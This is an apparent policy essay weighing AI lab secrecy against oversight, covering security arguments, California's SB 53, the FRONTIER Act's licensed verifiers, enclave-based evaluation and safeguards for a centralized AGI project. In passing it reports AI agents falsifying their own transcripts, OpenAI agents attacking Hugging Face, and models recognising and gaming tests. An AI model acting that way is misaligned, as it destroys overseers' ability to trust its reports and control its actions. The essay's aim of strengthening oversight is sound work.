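Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Lock Down the Labs*, a June 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*, that secrecy helps prevent misalignment by protecting the leading country's lead. He writes that a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, enough, for example, to spend an extra six months on alignment research at the most dangerous stage. A lead of one or two months would leave no room for that. He thinks the training methods that American companies could keep from China may be worth as much as a ten- to hundredfold increase in computing power.

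The security he wants would include isolated data centres, vetted researchers working in secure rooms, strict limits on what each team knows, and the threat of prison for leaks. He accepts that stricter security might slow each company by 10%, and that one company alone would hesitate to adopt it because its domestic rivals would gain on it. If every American company adopted it, though, the country would still progress at 90% of its former speed and keep the resulting advantage, which it would otherwise lose entirely to theft.

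If Aschenbrenner is right, the worked example overstates the harm from secrecy. Suppose the extra time halves the chance of misalignment from 10% to 5%. Even if overseers miss 70% of problems, the net harm falls from 0.21 to 0.11, and secrecy is the better choice. But this result holds only if the lead lasts and the leader uses it for safety.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) doubts that leads last, citing a measured performance gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Aschenbrenner could answer that poor security helped China catch up, so the figure doesn't show whether a better-protected lead would last. He predicted in 2024 that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period is over, and outsiders still can't tell whether he was right.

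A longer lead might not make the trailing country more cautious, either. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a moderately hostile country that is behind leaves a risky technology alone until it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in related work a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high, and Aschenbrenner expects enmity to be very high.

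Strict security could also slow down the safety research that the lead is supposed to allow. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* describes much of this research as trying things on the most capable model and seeing how it responds. Under strict security, fewer people could use that model, experiments would wait for approval, and researchers might not be able to take out the data they need to study the model's internals. Safety work would probably suffer more than capabilities work, according to the essay. If the chance of misalignment doubled to 20% as a result, the expected harm with a cleared team would rise from 0.07 to 0.18, and secrecy would no longer be worthwhile.

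The essay still calls strict security a minimal burden to accept for developing something so dangerous. It disagrees with Aschenbrenner mainly about how large that burden is. The relevant measures are fairly clear: how many months of safety research a lead would add, and how many the restrictions would take away.

### Which thieves can security stop?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also treat AI as a matter of national security, but they think keeping out the best spy agencies is implausible. Trying would take years and drive away many researchers at American companies, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most of them. They would design security to stop terrorists and insiders who might release a model on principle. They think publicly releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons may be far worse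 than a rival superpower having a copy.

On this view, the harm of a theft depends on the thief, so a single number for all thefts is misleading. Suppose a public leak does five times as much harm as theft by a rival state. Cutting the chance of a leak by 4 percentage points then prevents more expected harm than cutting the chance of state theft by 15. The measures against a leak, such as multi-factor authentication and staff screening, also require little secrecy.

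Hendrycks and colleagues also think secrecy between great powers is dangerous. They expect states to sabotage, perhaps with cyberattacks, any rival AI project that seems to be heading for dominance, and they think fear of sabotage would deter such projects. A country that can't see what a rival's data centre is doing might attack one that only runs chatbots. Inspections would reduce that risk, so some openness would protect the project itself.

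This deterrence depends on rivals noticing a dangerous project in time, which would be difficult if most of the progress came from software. Such inspections would inform foreign governments, but Congress and the public might still learn nothing. The inspections could show that a country wasn't training a dangerous new model, but they couldn't show whether a few officials were misusing an existing one.

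The main factual disagreement with Aschenbrenner is over whether government-assisted security can stop Chinese spies. He compares AI developers to quantitative trading firms, which keep valuable secrets even though an employee could pass them on in an hour's conversation. The comparison is useful, but those firms mainly guard against competitors, who have far fewer means of spying than a state.

Kokotajlo agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that China will find out, and concludes that American overseers should know too. If secrecy lowered the risk of theft only from 40% to 35%, the gain would be 0.05, less than the loss of 0.07 with the cleared team. Kokotajlo also estimates in the AI Futures Project essay that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to safety cases and the search for misalignment. He expects company leaders and officials to exaggerate the drawbacks of openness,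 and argues that the arguments in a safety case do little to help a rival go faster.

The estimate of brainpower is a guess, and a thousand times as many reviewers wouldn't find a thousand times as many problems, because many would find the same ones or lack the access to find any. Kokotajlo and the supporters of cleared review therefore also disagree about how many problems a large outside community would find that a small expert team would miss.

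### Does the language of national security lower standards?

Some critics think that talk of a race with China makes AI less safe even before officials classify anything. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) compares AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk, proposed that nuclear power should never expose the public to a risk of more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, and that engineers should design for far fewer. He thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept.

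Starr developed these ideas during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that a race is no excuse for abandoning standards. They argue that AI companies now use competition with China to justify setting looser standards for themselves. Looser standards could also weaken national security, because an enemy could exploit unreliable AI in weapons or power grids. That would reduce the security gains as well as increase the harms weighed against them.

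The nuclear comparison supports the criticism of secrecy more than the claim that arms races are compatible with safety. Standards held up better where the public could see them. Starr's limit was for civilian power stations, while American weapons scientists in the same period badly underestimated the yield of the bomb that spread fallout from Bikini Atoll.

Hendrycks and colleagues want a national-security approach, but they share the fear of falling standards. They write that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. By their account, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and a 10% risk is more than 30,000 times higher.

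Abiri criticizes governments that drop safety rules to win the AI race, but his criticism also applies to secrecy that makes rules impossible to enforce. He thinks these governments overestimate both how much rules slow companies down and how long a lead lasts. He argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, though much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation. A rule that requires a developer to report a test result may take very little time to follow, but one that makes it wait for a secret review could delay it by weeks.

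*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to his essays, goes further and argues that describing AI as a struggle between nations helps to create the dangerous race it warns about. This depends on how rivals respond. If China is already moving as fast as it can, as Kokotajlo believes of rivals in general, American rhetoric and secrecy can hardly speed it up, but if its leaders are still undecided, a secret American project could persuade them to take more risks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a reason to think governments could choose not to race. In its model, a country can pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and fear of an uncontrolled AI can outweigh the benefit of a risky win.

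## Can secrets be kept while overseers are let in?

Secrecy does less harm if overseers can still find most problems, so lawmakers and researchers have proposed ways to give overseers the information they need without exposing it to thieves. Some would publish everything except a few dangerous details. Others would give access to a few trusted reviewers, test models inside locked hardware, or restrict what officials may classify.

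### Publish most things and redact the rest

Daniel Kokotajlo's own remedy, in his AI Futures Project essay, begins with chief executives promising in public not to train AGI secretly. Company commitments and government rules would then make it hard to break the promise unnoticed:

- Once a model reached certain scores on agreed tests, the company would keep a public table of its best internal results.
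- At least 10,000 outside researchers would have monitored access to every model the company was still using internally.
- The company would publish its safety case, keep it current and invite comments. Employees could criticise it online without asking permission.

Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball had proposed a simpler list in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They wanted developers to announce major new capabilities on first observing them, publish safety cases and the goals they train models to follow, and protect whistleblowers.

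These measures would again allow publication, outside audits and reports from employees, and would give legislators and journalists information to ask about. The weights and training code would stay inside the company. Giving so many researchers access is the riskiest part. If each of 10,000 people sent a model 1,600 questions, the company would give out 16 million answers, about as many as Anthropic says three Chinese developers collected from Claude. The company could cap the number of questions and watch for suspicious patterns, but a cap would also limit what honest researchers could find.

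Nobody has tried the whole package, but Anthropic tried one piece in April 2026, when it described Mythos's hacking abilities and withheld the model. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, from a later Kokotajlo project, also addresses how soon each group should learn about experiments and training runs. A three-month delay would make a table of scores less useful to rivals, but overseers would also get the scores three months late.

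Another question is who must justify a decision to publish or withhold. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that evaluators such as METR must justify in advance everything they want to make public. It favours making all research public, but that would expose the training methods that rivals most want. A narrower rule would make publication the default and require the company to justify each redaction.

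### California's redaction rules

SB 53 comes close to that rule. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, and every frontier developer to publish a report with each new model. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) explains that companies may redact these documents only as far as necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) also requires them to keep the unredacted information for five years.

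But the law doesn't assign anyone to routinely compare the two versions. The attorney general can sue a company for up to $1 million per violation, but first needs some reason to suspect one. If a company removed an account of a model deceiving its testers and cited security as the reason, it might never have to justify the removal to anyone who had read the passage.

State officials see more than the public does. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Developers also report critical safety incidents. The state's public-records law doesn't cover the summaries or the incident reports.

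According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), officials may share the incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to security and trade secrets. From January 2027, the emergency office must produce an annual report that combines the incidents and leaves out identifying details. This report could show whether incidents were becoming more common, but not which companies had them.

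### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

If companies redact their reports, someone independent needs to read the redacted parts. Clearing outside experts in advance, as CNAS proposes, would allow audits of classified models while revealing secrets to only a few more people. But agencies can revoke those clearances, just as presidents can dismiss inspectors general. The privacy board's report on the NSA's telephone programme was frank, but a leak had already made the programme public.

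The most detailed proposal for independent review is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The strictest rules in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each must hire an independent verification organisation with a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The process has five steps:

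1. The verifier asks for whatever unredacted records, systems and staff interviews it reasonably needs. The developer can impose security rules, but the verifier must report any material limit on its access.
2. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, so the developer can't edit it first.
3. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems. The verifier then has seven days to judge whether the response is adequate.
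4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.
5. If the verifier ever finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The verifier covers internal models as well as released ones. The Under Secretary can read the unredacted report and rule on whether a redaction is too broad, including when a state attorney general challenges it. This improves on SB 53. But the Under Secretary serves in an administration that may share the developer's wish for secrecy, and the bill exempts the reports from the Freedom of Information Act.

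The FRONTIER Act would also require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. SB 53 counts a loss of control as such an incident only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so it would probably have covered the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face.

Who appoints, pays and removes a reviewer differs between these arrangements.

| Reviewer | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can remove |
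|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared outside evaluator | The developer or agency that wants the test | Usually the same body | The agency, by revoking the clearance |
| Inspector general of a large department | The president, with the Senate's consent | Congress | The president |
| FRONTIER Act verifier | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The Under Secretary, by revoking the licence; possibly the developer |
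| Under Secretary who licenses verifiers | The Secretary of Commerce | Congress | Presumably the secretary |

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that competition will keep verifiers honest, because each will build a track record, developers will avoid slow or incompetent ones, and the government can withdraw the licence of any that does biased or shoddy work. The idea comes from a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which private regulators would compete to meet goals that the government sets.

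Developers might also look for a lenient verifier. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks that sold mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the ratings were often far too generous. The bill requires verifiers to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. A verifier must also lose its licence for certain failures, such as approving models that turn out to be too dangerous and giving no warning of the problem. But the bill doesn't say whether a developer may drop a verifier after a critical report.

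Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. The records would also need to be protected from the models, since METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified their own transcripts.

The bill is weaker on abuse of power. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons, serious harm that a model does without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping control. The definition uses the same thresholds for casualties and damage as SB 53, and also excludes lawful federal activity. It would not cover executives who used an obedient model to gain political influence. The bill's safety standard is also loose, because a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

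A developer could also delay the public report on a model it supplied under confidentiality for security reasons, as long as it sent the report to the Under Secretary. If the developer only ever supplied the model to trusted partners on those terms, the public might never get a report.

Another part of the bill would limit secret government intervention. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to send the order to congressional committees within three days. The secretary would also have to publish final orders, with redactions. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final one 90 days, unless the secretary made a new finding. Neither the president nor any other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way. These rules would make it harder for officials to reject a model privately, as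 Axios says they have done, though they could still give a different reason, such as export control.

In exchange, states would lose much of their power. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53 among the laws the bill is meant to override. States could no longer impose new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers, although state attorneys general could choose to receive reports and help enforce the federal rules. A single national system would be simpler for companies, but more dangerous if the federal government were helping to keep the secret.

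Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Trahan and four colleagues introduced HB9925 on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). OpenAI supports the bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). But by mid-September, none of the AI bills that cleared a committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). HB9925 will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January.

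### Testing a model without seeing it

Even a licensed verifier has to look at a company's secrets, and somebody might leak them. Technical methods could let an evaluator check a model without seeing it.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators have secrets too. If a developer sees the test questions, it can train the model to pass the test. They compare this to what Volkswagen did. Its cars recognised official emissions tests from clues such as steering wheel position and air pressure, and cut pollution properly only during the tests.

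A model's owner and its evaluator each have information they want to hide, and each needs information from the other. They conflict when each side needs something that the other wants to keep private. For example, the evaluator may need to inspect the model's internals, while the owner may need to watch the evaluator to be sure nobody is stealing them.

Evaluators usually send their questions through the developer's servers, which can record them. A developer can promise to keep no records, but evaluators have no clear way to check. ARC-AGI's creators therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions from their reasoning test and held back the fully private set.

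A secure enclave could protect both sides. It is a sealed part of a processor whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. Suppose an evaluator has 2,000 secret questions that give a model opportunities to deceive people. The test could work like this:

1. The evaluator and the developer agree on a program to run the test, and both read its code.
2. They load it into the enclave. The chip signs a statement that identifies the exact program, using a key that the manufacturer built in, and both sides check the statement.
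3. The developer encrypts the weights and the evaluator encrypts the questions, so that only the enclave can unlock them.
4. The program asks the questions and scores the answers. It also computes a fingerprint of the weights, a short number that changes if anyone alters them.
5. The program releases the fingerprint and the score, for example that the model deceived the tester in 60 of 2,000 cases. It then erases everything else.

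This would make outside audits safer and published scores more believable. A second team could test a model with the same fingerprint using its own questions. If the chip is secure, almost nothing else leaks. In 2024 Andrew Trask and colleagues demonstrated a basic version, but Bucknall and colleagues note that it could run only standard tests and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

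Such a test can't show whether customers or employees use the same model, unless the machines running that model also report its fingerprint. It also can't show whether the model recognised the test, whether the company has models it never submitted, or who uses the model and for what. A fixed program can't follow up a surprise the way METR's investigators did when they worked out what "PHASEONE" was.

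Another tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which can show mathematically that an answer came from a model with a particular fingerprint without revealing the weights. It could catch a developer that passes off the model's answer to a different question as the answer to the auditor's, which Goyal and colleagues needed deep access to detect. But producing the proof takes far more computing power than producing the answer, and existing designs let the developer see the whole audit.

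A neutral organisation could instead look at both sides' secrets and report the result. This needs no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust whoever ran it.

Hiding the test from the developer also limits how much the developer can help. After METR's predecessor tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their method. Bucknall and colleagues think giving evaluators more access could provide much of that benefit while keeping them independent.

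### Limits on what officials may hide

None of these methods would make the government publish its own rules. Under the ordinary classification order, officials normally set a declassification date within ten years, so a classified assessment of a model could stay secret long after everyone had stopped using the model. A one-year limit would suit AI better. Officials could extend it for an attack method that still worked, but would have to give a reason each time.

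Officials could also be required to review secrets for release without waiting for a request. A Just Security article proposed this while the Biden administration was drafting its AI rules for national-security agencies. Agencies would list their AI systems and review for release the lists, impact assessments, studies of whether the systems work, and the policies and legal memos behind them. They could withhold operational details but should be able to publish general rules and legal reasoning. If redactions left a document unintelligible, they would write an unclassified summary.

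Officials must review the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's significant opinions and release as much of them as practicable. The published opinions typically describe a surveillance programme, how agencies broke the rules and why the court considered the programme lawful. In the same way, the government could publish how it chooses trusted partners for a new AI model and how a developer can appeal, while keeping the hacking test and its threshold secret. This would give Congress, the public and the courts more information.

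But officials in the executive branch would still decide what was practicable, and agencies don't always follow disclosure rules well. Just Security reports that agencies often publish privacy assessments years after a system starts operating. The FBI's assessment of one system that uses AI to score tips from the public doesn't mention AI.

In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht proposes that civilian agencies work on AI alongside the intelligence agencies, so that Congress can still see enough to correct mistakes. He also favours an investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence about an accident but can't write regulations. Such a body could have entered OpenAI without an invitation after the Hugging Face attack and chosen its own questions. It would see sensitive company records, and would need clearances if the accident involved a classified system. Leicht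 would like it even better if outside organisations had similar powers.

Leicht supports the FRONTIER Act and wants Congress to pass something soon, even if it is imperfect. He worries that a law written after a crisis would give the executive more power, as the Patriot Act did. But a flawed FRONTIER Act would displace state laws already in force.

### Would safety features survive in a secret project?

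Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a much more secretive arrangement, in which the US government brings AGI development into one project under its control. The design doesn't assume that this would be wise. Its main safeguards are:

- Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, though longer pauses would need approval from more senior people.
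- Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts. The board would review a safety case before training began, after the initial stage of training, before internal use and before a model gained new permissions. The project could continue only if a supermajority approved.
- Staff could take a safety objection to a panel modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, which has three members, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command. Somebody else could present the objection to keep the employee anonymous.
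- An audit team, perhaps under a special inspector general, would examine how the project managed risks. A separate team would estimate the risks without having to decide what to do about them.

Most of these measures could work in secret. A worker can stop a training run without the public knowing, and the Navy's reactor programme suggests that strict internal checks can last for decades. The project could also set one safety threshold for everybody, so no company would have to lower its standards to keep up with a domestic rival.

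Checks that involve outsiders would be much weaker. The Pentagon's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and the department must make the reports public within 60 days, except for material that could endanger national security. Hastings-Woodhouse considers this a useful example, but officials could use the exception to remove anything that revealed what an AI model could do. The board might recruit from METR, Redwood Research and similar groups, and many AI company employees might join the project itself. Few qualified people would then be left outside to notice the board's mistakes.

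The design does little to prevent abuse of power. The board would decide whether a model was technically safe, but not how the government should use it. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends planning for an internal power grab but otherwise leaves power concentration outside the scope of the design. A president could use a model that had passed every checkpoint for private aims, and Congress could object only if it found out. Because an act of Congress would create the board, the project's existence would probably be public, so the design doesn't really test complete secrecy.

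### Which gaps would remain?

The proposals would do more to help overseers find misalignment than abuse. Verifiers and accident investigators could ask for records of who uses a model and for what, but neither has a clear duty to look for a seizure of power that looks legal and has hurt nobody.

| Proposal | Internal review | Outside audit | Publication | Employee's report | Legislature, courts and press |
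|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's disclosure plan | More outside criticism to answer | Thousands of monitored researchers | Capabilities and safety cases | Freedom to criticise in public | More facts to pursue |
| SB 53 | Regular assessments of internal risks | Not required | Redacted reports, with no routine check | Protection for some safety staff | Incident reports, if officials share them |
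| Cleared evaluators and inspectors general | Little change | Access to classified models | Only what the government clears | More people with clearances to tell | Reports to Congress |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers must answer findings | Deep access at the largest developers | Officials can review redactions | No new protection | Emergency orders go to committees |
| Enclaves and cryptographic proofs | A second check on results | Secret tests of secret models | More credible scores | No change | Indirect help only |
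| Limits on classification | Little change | Older results to check | Rules and legal reasoning | Fewer facts that are a crime to reveal | More evidence for lawsuits and hearings |
| Civilian agency and accident investigator | Little change | Power to demand evidence after an accident | Accident reports | Another place to go | A source outside the intelligence agencies |
| Safeguards for a central AGI project | Strong powers to pause | Mostly insiders with clearances | Redacted reports | An anonymous panel | Reports to Congress, but little say over use |
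| **Gap if governments adopted them all** | Leaders may abuse a model that passes every test | Auditors may miss undeclared models and authorised misuse | The executive branch still judges most security redactions | Giving classified evidence to the press remains a crime | Congress may not act, and courts may defer |
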